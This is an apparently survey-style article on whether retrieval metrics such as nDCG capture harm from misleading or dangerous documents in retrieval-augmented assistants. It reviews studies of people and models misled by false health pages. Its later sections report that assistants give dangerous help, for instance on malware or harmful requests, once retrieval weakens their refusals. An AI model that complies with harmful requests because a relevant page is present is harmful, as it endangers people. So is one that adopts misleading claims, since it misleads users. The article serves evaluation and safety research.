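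Hard distractors also had more effect at the beginning or end of the prompt than in the middle. In real search results, relevant and distracting passages both tend to rank near the top, so an order that puts relevant passages in the most influential positions puts distracting ones there too. Cuconasu and colleagues tried several ways of ordering real results, and none was significantly better than a random shuffle.

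Two other results also suggest that the order of the passages has little effect. The trained version of UDCG, which has a weight for each position, reached an average correlation of 0.643, against 0.640 for the version that ignores position. *Less is More for RAG* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a reranker that raised nDCG@5 from 0.082 to 0.101 on 2,724 questions, but the quality of the answers, measured by word overlap with the right ones, stayed at 0.23. The model received all five passages with or without the reranker, so only their order could change.

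Ranking still matters when more documents are available than the model receives. A harmful document in eleventh place has no effect if the model receives only the top ten. This supports a metric that weights every document above the cutoff equally, at least for assistants that pass all of them to the model.

### Measuring utility from answers or confidence

*Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) describes an earlier method, eRAG, which keeps the nDCG formula but changes the labels. It gives the assistant's model one document at a time, grades each answer against a reference answer and uses the grade as the document's gain. On Natural Questions, this raised the correlation between nDCG and the quality of the final answers to 0.51, from 0.18 with human labels. Labels from a separate language model did worst, at 0.05. Much of the problem with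 nDCG in this test therefore came from the labels rather than the formula.

The result did not carry over to larger models. Salemi and Zamani mainly used a model with only 60 million parameters. When Trappolini and colleagues included eRAG in their comparison, its average correlation was 0.18, far below that of ordinary nDCG. They attribute this to the lack of a penalty for distraction and their choice of word overlap to grade the answers.

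eRAG has the same gap as nDCG for harmful documents. If H leads the model to a wrong answer, H gets 0, and so does N if the model can't answer without help. But if the model already knows the answer and still gives it after reading N, N gets full credit, just like A.

Song and colleagues measure how much a passage reduces the model's uncertainty about its next words, which requires no reference answers, and drop any passage that doesn't reduce it enough. Across five sets of questions, this raised the average overlap with the right answers from 0.288 to 0.322 and shortened the prompts by 76%. When they sorted passages by the same measure but dropped none, the overlap stayed at 0.288. On the questions where they also computed nDCG, the version with the best answers had the lowest nDCG@5. These results favour leaving bad passages out, as filters do and as Carmel and colleagues' version of signed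 nDCG rewards.

*Evaluating the Utility of Grounding Documents with Reference-Free LLM-based Metrics* (2026) also relies on the model's confidence, and includes tests with models of 32 billion parameters. But confidence is a poor guide to harm. A persuasive page claiming that a herbal remedy cures an infection could make the model more certain of the wrong answer and still score well. Confidence and accuracy may rise together often enough on ordinary trivia questions for the method to work, but they may not in a data void, where every page repeats the same false claim. UDCG avoids this problem because its minus sign comes from a relevance label, but someone has to know the right answer to assign that label.

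This work has not produced a single replacement for nDCG. *Reasoning-Aware Utility Estimation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Saleminezhad, Ebrahimi and colleagues, November 2026) proposes another way to estimate utility. Two evaluation frameworks from October 2026, *AuditKIT* and *RAG-NIMBF*, report nDCG.

### Why UDCG doesn't measure danger

UDCG has been tested only on factual questions in English and on open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all released by early 2025. It also needs the model's output probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Dallaire expects distraction to matter less as models improve, but accepts that UDCG may predict accuracy better when a model is easily distracted.

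UDCG, like nDCG, gives credit to a harmful document that answers the question, a more basic safety problem that testing newer models would not fix. If someone asks how to build malware and the system retrieves a page of working instructions, *R* is +1 because the page contains the answer. If the model answers from that page with probability 0.9, the page's utility is 0.9, the same as A's in the example. Even a refusal may not lower the utility, because the formula counts any reply other than "NO-RESPONSE" as an answer.

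UDCG also ignores how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are. A passage that leads the model to name the wrong film can get the same score of −0.9 as one that leads it to recommend a fatal dose. Distraction depends on how likely a passage is to cause an error, while harm also depends on what happens when someone acts on the error.

### Scoring only the final answer

A simpler option is to ignore the documents and grade the assistant's answer. This captures effects that no score for individual documents can. For example, the assistant may warn the user that H contradicts A, or it may combine two accurate passages into a false conclusion. If the answer is right and safe even though H was in the prompt, H probably did that user no harm, unless the assistant also cited H and the user followed the link.

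Accuracy alone counts a wrong answer and "I don't know" equally as failures, just as nDCG gives both harmful and useless documents a zero. For Llama 70B in the test above, accuracy improved by less than two points while wrong answers fell by more than six. A team concerned about harm needs to count wrong answers separately from abstentions. It also needs a separate test for dangerous answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) found that the results of safety tests on a model without retrieval don't carry over to the same model with retrieval.

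The result also depends on the grading method. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) graded 171,228 answers both by exact match with the right answer and with a language model as judge. The two grades differed for 32% of the answers, all of which the judge accepted and exact match rejected. Giving the models more passages with varied content led to longer answers, which lowered the exact-match score but raised the judge's score.

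Graders that don't have the right answer are less reliable. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) found that these graders' scores correlated only weakly with human ratings. Scoring answers therefore still requires someone to establish the truth first.

Scoring answers also takes more work, because the assistant has to write a new answer whenever the list of documents changes. Salemi and Zamani estimate that eRAG, which gives the model one document at a time, can use up to 50 times less memory than running the model on the full list. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also titled *Beyond Relevance*, add that judgments of answers are hard to reuse, while labels on documents can serve for any later system. For example, comparing 20 versions of a retriever on 1,000 questions means writing and grading 20,000 answers. Document labels can be shared across all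 20 versions, so only newly found documents need labelling.

### Finding the cause of a bad answer

When an assistant gives a wrong answer, the grade alone doesn't show whether the retriever missed A, the retriever returned H, or the model misread good evidence. *AuditKIT* illustrates this with two retrievers and only six questions. The retrievers had nDCG@3 scores of 0.70 and 0.60, but both led to exactly correct answers on a third of the questions. Moving the question to the start of the prompt changed the answer scores but not the retrieval scores.

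Faithfulness to the retrieved text can also vary while nDCG stays the same. In *RAG-NIMBF*, nDCG doesn't depend on which model writes the answer, but the average faithfulness score ranged from 0.77 to 0.89 across five models. A developer who looked only at nDCG would miss this difference, and one who looked only at faithfulness might blame the retriever for it.

A more direct check is to remove one document at a time and ask again. If the answer becomes correct without H, then H was at least part of the cause. Amiraz and colleagues considered comparing answers with and without a passage, but preferred their abstention test partly because it takes little compute and doesn't require the model to write anything. With ten documents, the full check requires 11 answers per question. That is practical for investigating failures but a lot of compute for routine comparisons.

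How well a retrieval score predicts a score on the answer depends on the task and the assistant. Samuel and colleagues compared 15 retrieval systems in several assistants, scoring each answer by the share of expected facts it contained and supported with a citation. The correlation between ordinary nDCG and this share was 0.29 to 0.35 for short questions, but −0.02 to 0.14 for requests that needed a long report. α-nDCG, a variant that gives less credit for repeated facts, correlated more strongly on the reports, at 0.26 to 0.56. But neither α-nDCG nor the answer score penalises false statements, so an answer that included and cited every expected fact would get full marks even if it also contained a dangerous error.

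Retrieval scores were most weakly linked to answer scores for an assistant that searches, reads the results and searches again to fill the gaps. When Samuel and colleagues averaged the report scores for each retrieval system, α-nDCG correlated at 0.81 with the scores of an assistant that searched once, but at only 0.29 with those of the one that kept searching. Such an assistant can retrieve a harmful page in any of its searches, so a score for the first list of results would miss most of its exposure to harmful pages.

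## Whether misleading documents lead people and assistants to wrong answers

In experiments, both people and language models often believe misleading documents. A list that includes one can therefore leave readers worse off than no list at all, and a score built from gains of zero or more can't show that. A gain of zero would be right if readers ignored the document, because it would then only waste a place in the list, which nDCG already takes into account.

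### Search results and medical decisions

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues asked 60 students about ten medical treatments, such as cinnamon for diabetes and melatonin for jet lag. For each treatment, the students could answer "helps", "does not help" or "inconclusive". The correct answers came from Cochrane reviews, which combine the clinical evidence on a treatment. Five of the treatments help and five don't, so "inconclusive" always counted as wrong.

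For two of the treatments, each student answered without any search results. For each of the other eight, they saw ten results, either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse, and could open as many as they liked. The experimenters put the first correct result at either rank one or rank three. In the table, a harmful decision is one that is the opposite of the truth.

| Results shown | First correct result | Right decisions | Harmful decisions |
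|---|---|---|---|
| 8 incorrect, 2 correct | rank 3 | 23% | 41% |
| 8 incorrect, 2 correct | rank 1 | 23% | 35% |
| none | | 43% | 20% |
| 8 correct, 2 incorrect | rank 3 | 59% | 13% |
| 8 correct, 2 incorrect | rank 1 | 70% | 6% |

Students with mostly incorrect results did worse than students with no results, even though two correct pages were on the screen and one was always in the top three. Ordinary nDCG scores the mostly incorrect results higher. If each correct page has a gain of 1 and the pool has eight of them, these lists score about 0.21 or 0.35 on nDCG@10, depending on where the first correct page is, while an empty list scores 0.

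The experiment also gives a rough idea of how large a penalty should be. If each incorrect page subtracts a fixed amount, with the standard discount for rank, that amount has to be more than 0.44 to put both mostly incorrect lists below an empty one. It also has to be less than 1.79. Otherwise, the list with two incorrect pages above eight correct ones would also score below an empty list, even though students who saw it did better than those with no results. Sixty students and ten treatments are too few to settle the right value, but the range excludes zero.

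Such one-sided results are not unusual. Pogacar and colleagues cite an earlier audit of a major search engine, in which about 81% of the top ten results for treatment questions said the treatment helped and 7% said it didn't. People also tend to believe that treatments work. None of the 24 students who saw mostly incorrect results about cinnamon and diabetes got the answer right, compared with half of the 12 who saw no results.

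Knowing about a treatment gave students some protection against incorrect results. When most results were incorrect, students who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the others, but even the first group did no better than students who saw no results. Pogacar and colleagues concluded that an incorrect document could have a negative gain. They believed this idea was new to the field, but Keskustalo and colleagues had tried it in 2008.

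Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, reanalyzed the click records from this experiment and found that the last page a student opened predicted the decision better than the first. On the mostly incorrect lists, students were right 41% of the time if the last page was correct and 18% if it was incorrect. For the first page, the figures were 29% and 21%. They acknowledge that people may stop reading when they find a page that agrees with what they already thought, so the last page may not have caused the decision. Students also made 22 decisions on the mostly incorrect lists without clicking on anything, and more than half of those were harmful.

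### Misinformation that people do reject

A larger study found much less cause for concern. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, ran three online experiments on Covid-19 questions with 3,196 people. Participants saw either ten accurate results, or nine accurate results and a false one in the top three. They clicked the result they would use and rated how much they trusted one or more of the results.

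The preprint *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023) reports that only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked on it. On a five-point scale, participants trusted false results 1.56 points less than accurate ones, and a false result didn't reduce their trust in the accurate results below it. A banner warning that the sources' reputations were unknown did reduce that trust, which is a drawback of labelling doubtful results instead of ranking them lower.

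These false results were easy to recognise, because the researchers had picked ones that people in a pretest identified as false. Some in the third experiment claimed, for example, that Covid is a hoax. In the first experiment, 85% of participants supported vaccination. The study also measured clicks and trust, not what people believed afterwards, and it never showed more than one false result in ten.

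The two studies are compatible if people reject claims they recognise as false and are misled by the rest. A crude hoax page might then need only a gain close to N's, while a convincing page needs a penalty. The TREC health track made this distinction by ranking highly credible wrong pages as the worst. Searching for more information doesn't always help people recognise a false claim. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* found in randomised experiments that searching online to check a false news article could make people more likely to believe it.

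### From an assistant's mistake to a user's

Many search engines now put an AI-written answer above the results. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, tested what happens when that answer is wrong. They asked each of 261 people one of three treatment questions that Pogacar and colleagues had also used. With an ordinary page of search results, 65.9% answered correctly. When the page also had an AI overview set up to give the wrong answer, 43.2% did.

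People in the second group were about as confident as those in the first, but fewer of them opened any of the results (64% compared with 85%). A third group had the same wrong overview and a chatbot that coached them in judging sources. In that group, 52.2% answered correctly, which was not significantly different from the group with ordinary results. A misleading page that changes an assistant's answer can therefore harm a user who never sees the page, even when links to better sources are on the screen.

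### One document at a time

Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed test of how misleading health pages affect assistants, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*. They took 22 questions about Covid-19 and 27 about other health topics from the TREC health track, along with pages that its assessors had labelled as helpful or harmful. They added six sets of altered documents that a language model had produced to support the wrong answer. Six models then answered the questions with either no document or one. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether each answer took the right position on the treatment.

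The table shows the share of right answers on the general health questions, which the researchers asked in neutral wording. The last column shows results for the most damaging of the six altered sets.

| Model | No document | Helpful page | Misleading page | Altered document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 98.2% | 37.7% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 98.7% | 43.4% | 2.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 97.4% | 36.0% | 0.9% |
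| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 92.6% | 33.7% | 1.3% |
| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 96.5% | 34.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.6% | 93.9% | 38.3% | 0.4% |

Every model did worse with a single misleading page than with no document. The misleading page lowered GPT-4.1's score by 51 percentage points, while the helpful page raised it by only 9, so the loss was about 5.5 times the gain. The loss was 2.2 times the gain for GPT-5 and about equal to it for the DeepSeek model. A model that already answers most questions correctly without a document can lose much more from a misleading page than it can gain from a helpful one. These ratios are rough because the scores without a document are based on only 27 questions. But they suggest that the penalty for a misleading page, relative to the gain for a useful one, may need to rise as models get better at answering without documents.

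Misleading pages did less damage on the Covid-19 questions, where the models still answered between 58% and 80% correctly. Prior knowledge doesn't seem to explain this, since GPT-4.1 did about equally well on both sets of questions without a document. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained their models more carefully on pandemic misinformation than on lesser-known topics, such as duct tape for warts. But the most damaging altered documents reduced every model's accuracy on the Covid-19 questions to between 14% and 31%.

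The wording of the question mattered too. Amirshahi and colleagues wrote versions of the questions in which the user leaned towards the right answer or the wrong one, for example by saying that a doctor had recommended a treatment that doesn't work. With a misleading page, GPT-4.1 was right 51% of the time when the user leaned towards the right answer and 33% when the user leaned towards the wrong one. With a helpful page, the figures were 97% and 93%. A misleading page is therefore more harmful to someone who is already mistaken, which a single label for each query and document can't reflect.

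This experiment compares H with A and with an empty list, but not with N. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared H with N directly. A false passage that bore on the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points for every model and task. Filler text and off-topic passages, whether true or false, changed it by at most 6 points, apart from one case of 19. Neither the length of a passage nor its style explained the damage. This is strong evidence against giving N and H the same gain. Distracting documents may belong between N and H, since even the hard distractors that Amiraz and colleagues used did less damage than the false passages, though in a different test.

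### Whether newer models resist better

Several tests from 2026 use newer models as research agents, which search repeatedly and read many documents before they answer. *DRNOISE* (2026) gives them 100 questions, such as which supplier had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. No document states the right answer, but an agent can work it out by combining the records in either of two separate sets. The experimenters then add one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer.

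| Model | Right without the false document | Right with it | Switched from the right answer to the false one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

GPT-5.4 answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly when it was given every relevant record at once, along with the false document. When it had to search for itself, it always found at least one truthful record, but it made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and less often found a complete set of records. Telling it to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. More specific instructions raised it to 67, but they warned the model to check summaries against the underlying records, which nearly describes the trap.

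*DRNOISE* is a hard test because the false document is the only one with a direct answer. On the open web, a reliable page often states the truth just as plainly. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, used 100 research tasks that were more typical and counted how many of the final reports endorsed a particular false conclusion. They tested six combinations of open-source agent and language model, and Google's Gemini Deep Research. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion when there was no misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one.

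Five language models with access to search had already classified each of these documents as misleading. One of the five, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, also ran some of the agents. A model can therefore identify a page as misleading when asked, and still rely on it while writing a report. This is a point in favour of filtering first, because a separate check might catch what the assistant misses. But Zhu and colleagues kept only the documents that all five models classified as misleading, so their test doesn't measure how many misleading documents would get past a filter.

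A model's ability to answer questions is a poor guide to how well it resists misleading pages. GPT-5.4 and MiMo v2.5 did equally well on the clean version of *DRNOISE*, but MiMo switched to the false answer much more often. GPT-5 resisted misleading pages better than GPT-4.1 on Covid-19 (80% to 70%), but only slightly better on other health topics, where the small Llama model did about as well as GPT-4.1. Instructions to be balanced don't help much either. *ConflictScore* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-Mini and two other models, when given contradictory sources, often committed to one side even if the prompt told them to point out disagreements.

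The source of a false claim affects how often models accept it. In *DRNOISE*, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer 54% of the time when that answer appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post, and 84% of the time when it appeared in a trade publication. An official audit report had no more effect than the trade publication. As with people, an obviously doubtful page does less harm, but an ordinary-looking page is enough to mislead.

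### How often real systems show misleading pages

In all these experiments, the researchers gave the reader the misleading pages. The results show how much harm a page does once it is in the list, but not how often it gets there, which depends heavily on the topic and the wording of the query.

*How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), an audit of TikTok's search function, looked at searches by people who had noticed a possible symptom of breast cancer. When the queries used the language of alternative medicine, 68 of the 76 result lists had possible misinformation in the top ten, and the first such result was typically in second place. When they used clinical vocabulary, only about 7% of the cancer-related results were possible misinformation, but the query "evidence-based breast cancer recovery" returned it in 15 of 55 results.

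The rates for AI assistants vary too. Planted pages reached a far larger share of answers in the data-void tests by Guerra and colleagues than Kremlin claims did in the tests by Alyukov and colleagues. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites tests by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. In the first, ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong about the source of a quotation in 146 of 200 attempts. In a follow-up in 2025, AI search engines cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. These are errors in attributing text, and an assistant can make them even when every page it retrieves is accurate.

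None of these audits measures how often a misleading page turns a right answer into a wrong one in everyday use. To estimate that, a researcher would have to rerun real queries through the assistant with the misleading pages removed from the results.

### Whether more misleading pages do more harm

For assistants, the first misleading page often causes most of the harm, but a signed metric that adds up penalties treats each further page as adding to it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) put different numbers of fabricated documents among ten search results. Models accepted the false claim 88.1% of the time with one such document and at least 98.0% of the time with five or more. Zhu and colleagues also found no consistent increase after the first document.

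Accuracy fell more gradually in the tests by Eletter and colleagues, but even there, errors in the first half of the passages reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy about twice as much as errors in the rest. A plain sum does not level off in this way. If H has a gain of −3, three such documents at the top of a list subtract 6.4 points, more than twice as much as one. A metric could limit the total penalty, or count only whether the list contains a convincing misleading page.

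### Whether good pages make up for bad ones

Good pages can offset misleading ones, but they may have to outnumber them. Amirshahi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten passages on each question, eight from helpful pages and two from altered documents. It answered all the general health questions correctly when the question's wording was neutral or leaned towards the truth. With the proportions reversed, it got only 4% right for the most damaging set of altered documents, even when the wording leaned towards the truth. The majority always came first, so the test can't separate the effect of numbers from that of rank. Pogacar and colleagues, whose experiment inspired this one, found the same pattern in people, though less extreme.

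A helpful page only partly offset the harm from a misleading one. With only the most damaging altered document, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time on questions that leaned towards the truth. Adding a helpful page raised this to between 39% and 45%, still far below the 92.5% it achieved with no documents. The helpful page also has to state the right answer directly. When *DRNOISE* replaced one set of records with a report that did so, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63 out of 100.

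A relevance-based ranker may not supply that majority of good pages. When Amirshahi and colleagues had a standard reranker choose ten passages from the whole mixture, about 94% of the passages it chose for the general health questions came from altered documents, and GPT-4.1 answered 13% of the neutral questions correctly. Altered documents made up 77% of the mixture, so the reranker selected them disproportionately. The mixture was unrealistic, with six altered documents for every helpful one.

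### Whether rank matters

Rank affects what people read more than what they believe. In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, the odds that someone clicked an accurate result fell by about 16% with each step down the list, but people trusted low-ranked results as much as high-ranked ones. At that rate, the tenth result is about a quarter as likely to get a click as the first, close to the usual nDCG discount of 0.29 at that rank. In the study by Pogacar and colleagues, moving the first correct page from rank three to rank one raised accuracy from 59% to 70% on the mostly correct lists, but the overall effect of rank was not statistically significant. A penalty discounted by rank is therefore reasonable for human readers, since a misleading page does less harm if fewer people see it.

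For assistants, a document's rank hardly matters once the model receives it. When Zhu and colleagues placed misleading documents at the front of the search results, 66.2% of reports adopted the false conclusion, compared with 65.5% when the documents were spread through the list and 64.5% when they were at the back. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) showed that a single false page at the top can mislead leading models, but did not test lower positions.

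In the tests with one helpful page (A) and one altered document (H), GPT-4.1 did slightly better when the altered document came first, but it did far worse with either order than with no documents. The usual discount gives a higher score when the helpful page comes first. If A has a gain of 3 and H a gain of −3, A then H scores 1.11, H then A scores −1.11, and an empty list scores 0. For both orders to score below an empty list, H would need a gain below −4.8 with the discount, or below −3 if every document the model receives has the same weight.

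## Whether dangerous documents lead assistants to give dangerous help

Unlike a misleading document, a dangerous one can be entirely accurate. A language model that refuses a harmful request on its own may help once it has a relevant page. Tests, mostly on small, open models, show that this happens. Most of these tests also show that retrieval can weaken a model's refusals even when every retrieved page is harmless.

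### Documents that contain the answer

The most controlled test is *RAG-Safety-Bench*, from September 2026. It put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with related articles that didn't contain it, and with harmless articles on unrelated subjects. The experimenters supplied the articles directly, so retriever quality couldn't affect the results. A separate language model checked whether each reply gave the dangerous information in a reference answer.

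| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Related articles | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Average | 16.9% | 66.2% | 12.4% | 1.7% |

Giving models the article with the answer roughly quadrupled the average rate. This probably overstates the effect, because the reference answers came from the same articles, so a reply with different but equally dangerous information would count as a miss. Three automatic classifiers judged safety separately, and a reply counted as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The resulting unsafe rates were lower than the rates in the table, partly because the classifiers passed some replies that they probably should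 have flagged, such as descriptions of historical events. Every model still had its highest unsafe rate when it was given the article with the answer. The classifiers agreed with each other only moderately, so a metric that relies on just one of them for its labels could be unreliable.

A low rate of unsafe answers can also mean that a model is bad at using documents. An and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, which seemed safe with retrieval, refused 22% of harmless questions even though the answer was in the passages. The five models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* don't fit this explanation, since those that did better on harmless questions tended to give fewer harmful answers.

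A retriever has to find a dangerous document before an assistant can use it. In tests by BehnamGhader and colleagues, the best retriever put the matching harmful passage in the top five for 82% of requests. Two of the six retrievers were built on language models with safety training, but this did little to stop them from retrieving harmful passages. One was the best retriever, and the other ranked the matching passage first for 49% of requests. All three language models tested produced more harmful answers when given retrieved passages. A safety classifier flagged 67% of Llama 3 8B's answers when the model was given ten passages.

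Their collection contained a harmful passage written for each request. In ordinary Wikipedia, An and colleagues found a harmful answer in only about one in twenty sets of results. How often a model receives dangerous documents therefore depends heavily on the collection, but the risk is large once it has one. For a harmful request, H and N clearly shouldn't have the same gain.

### Unsafe answers from safe documents

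An and colleagues asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five Wikipedia passages. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for five of the models. A set of passages counts as unsafe if at least one passage in it is unsafe.

| Model | No documents | Safe set | Unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
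| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

Llama 3 8B was about four times as likely to give an unsafe answer with an unsafe set of documents as with a safe one. But safe sets were so much more common that they accounted for 82% of its unsafe answers. Overall, 9.2% of its answers were unsafe. A perfect filter that replaced every unsafe set with a safe one would lower that rate only to 7.9%, still far above the 0.3% without retrieval. The filter would undo about 15% of the increase that retrieval caused, and the share for GPT-4o is similar.

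These calculations depend on the labels. An and colleagues counted a passage as unsafe only if two classifiers agreed, so some of the "safe" sets may have contained useful dangerous information. But they also looked at individual cases and found two ways harmless passages led to harmful answers. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, for example by turning an explanation of how to counter climate change denial into a speech promoting denial. In other cases it added dangerous details from its own training, although it had been told to use only the passages. An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse questions but not to be careful when summarising sources.

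*RAG-Safety-Bench* only partly supports this finding. Related articles that did not contain the answer clearly raised the rate of unsafe replies for Qwen and raised it slightly for Phi-4, but the other three models gave unsafe replies no more often than they did without documents. One possible reason for the difference is that *RAG-Safety-Bench* used a stricter check, keeping a question only if a language model judged that the related articles did not answer it. It also tested different models on different questions.

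Unrelated articles gave the safest results, partly because the models often replied that the documents lacked the information. A model that gives this reply hasn't necessarily identified the request as harmful, and might answer it if given a document that contained the information.

Refusals also become less common when models can search for themselves. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, gave five small models access to Wikipedia or the web. With Wikipedia, the average refusal rate fell from 97% to 80% on one set of harmful requests and from 84% to 63% on another. Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering raised these rates to only 85% and 72%. More accurate or deeper retrieval made little difference to safety. Yu and colleagues conclude that the effect is largely independent of the content retrieved, but this conclusion seems too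 strong given the results for unrelated documents.

### The role of relevance

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested how much a model's harmful help depends on the web page and how much on the way the page reaches the model. They paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages on the same topics and ran them on eight open models. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

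| How the model gets the page | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| It fetches a relevant page before seeing the harmful request | 2.44 |
| The prompt includes the text of a relevant page | 2.47 |
| It fetches a relevant page after seeing the harmful request | 2.66 |
| It fetches an unrelated page after seeing the harmful request | 1.72 |

When the models fetched a relevant page after seeing the request, the share of replies scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Nawal and colleagues attribute part of this to a "commitment bias", in which a model that has already fetched a page for a request becomes less likely to refuse it. The three conditions with a relevant page used the same pages, so any metric based on document labels would give them the same score.

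Even pages that argued against the harmful behaviour made the models more compliant. The average score was 2.25 with the most discouraging pages and 2.91 with the most helpful ones. Compared with having no page, the most discouraging pages raised the score about 40% as much as the most helpful ones did. One model that had refused a request complied fully when given a page for fire wardens about evacuation and reporting incidents. The harmful details in such replies were often missing from the page, which suggests that the topic prompted the model to use what it already knew. When Nawal and colleagues masked the topic-specific words, the models refused again.

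This result is a problem for any metric that scores documents, because a safety warning is useful to a person and deserves a positive gain but can make a weakly trained model more dangerous. Giving such warnings a negative gain would encourage search engines to hide them. Relevance, which nDCG rewards, also seems to be what weakens the refusals.

The effect was much smaller on most of the closed models that Nawal and colleagues tested. Discouraging pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, from levels already close to complete refusal, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.61. These models are no longer the strongest available, so the size of the effect in current assistants is uncertain. The discouraging and helpful pages came from different websites and differed in other ways, such as length, which may account for some of the gap between their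 effects.

### Penalties for documents, searches and answers

If much of the risk comes from the model's behaviour, removing bad documents should have little effect. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeSearch* on agents that write their own search queries. The table shows their results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 313 harmful requests and ordinary trivia questions.

| System | Harmful answers | Trivia questions right |
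|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 14.3% | 39.2% |
| Search agent | 27.3% | 45.5% |
| Agent trained to give correct answers | 36.3% | 54.9% |
| The same agent with unsafe documents removed | 35.2% | 55.1% |
| The same agent with unsafe searches blocked | 31.1% | 54.6% |
| Agent trained for safety as well | 0.2% | 54.9% |

Training for correct answers made the agent both more useful and more harmful. Similarly, in the tests by Li and colleagues, training for relevance alone increased the share of risky tools. Removing unsafe documents reduced harmful answers by about one percentage point. Training the agent for safety nearly eliminated harmful answers without reducing accuracy on the trivia questions.

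This safety training gave positive and negative scores to search queries and final answers, not to documents. The agent gained 1 point for a safe query and lost 3.5 for an unsafe one, and later queries counted slightly less, as lower ranks do in nDCG. It also gained points for a safe and helpful final answer and lost points for an unsafe one. Most of the improvement came from scoring the answer, since an agent trained without the query scores still gave harmful answers to only 5.8% of the requests.

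The safer agent also searched on 5% of the harmful requests, compared with 69% for the agent trained only for correct answers. A metric for the safer agent's search results would therefore have no list to score for most of these requests.

Penalties for documents may still be useful in other collections. Zhan and colleagues searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, where few passages are dangerous enough to be worth removing, and they acknowledge that the open web contains more. Filtering might do more in a collection like the one BehnamGhader and colleagues built. But measuring only the documents would have missed nearly all of the harm in this experiment, so teams also need to test the assistant's answers to harmful requests.

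### The same page for different people

A dangerous document's gain has to depend on the user as well as the page. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) defines harm in terms of the user's request, intent and circumstances, including their role and authorisation. Changing the authorisation can change whether a request is harmful, even if the topic and wording stay similar. *RAG-Safety-Bench* similarly says that a trained intelligence officer, a layperson and a schoolchild should not all receive the same information. The system's purpose also matters. An and colleagues suggest that answering legal questions from a collection of statutes may not count as the unauthorised practice of law, although their test treated it as unsafe.

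Classifiers given only the page miss much of this. Nawal and colleagues ran a safety classifier on pages alone, and it flagged 39% of those that directly supported a harmful request and 19% of those that most strongly opposed one. Given the harmful request and the page together, it flagged 86% of the pairs and none of 488 harmless pairs. But when they replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the same pages, it flagged only 35%.

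Nawal and colleagues treat that drop as a weakness because someone with bad intentions can make an innocent-looking request. But letting the page through may be correct when the reader is honest, and the classifier can't distinguish the two cases from the request and the page alone.

If each page has a single label, a metric scores it the same way for every user, whatever their purpose. Suppose a system has ranked two useful background pages first and can add an accurate page about a toxin in third place. The toxin page has a gain of 3 for a scientist working on a treatment and −30 for someone planning to hurt people. The discount for third place halves these gains to 1.5 and −15. If nine in ten users are scientists and the system can't tell who is asking, showing the page changes the average score by (0.9 × 1.5) − (0.1 × 15) = −0.15. The system should therefore withhold the page, even though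 most users have a good reason to read it.

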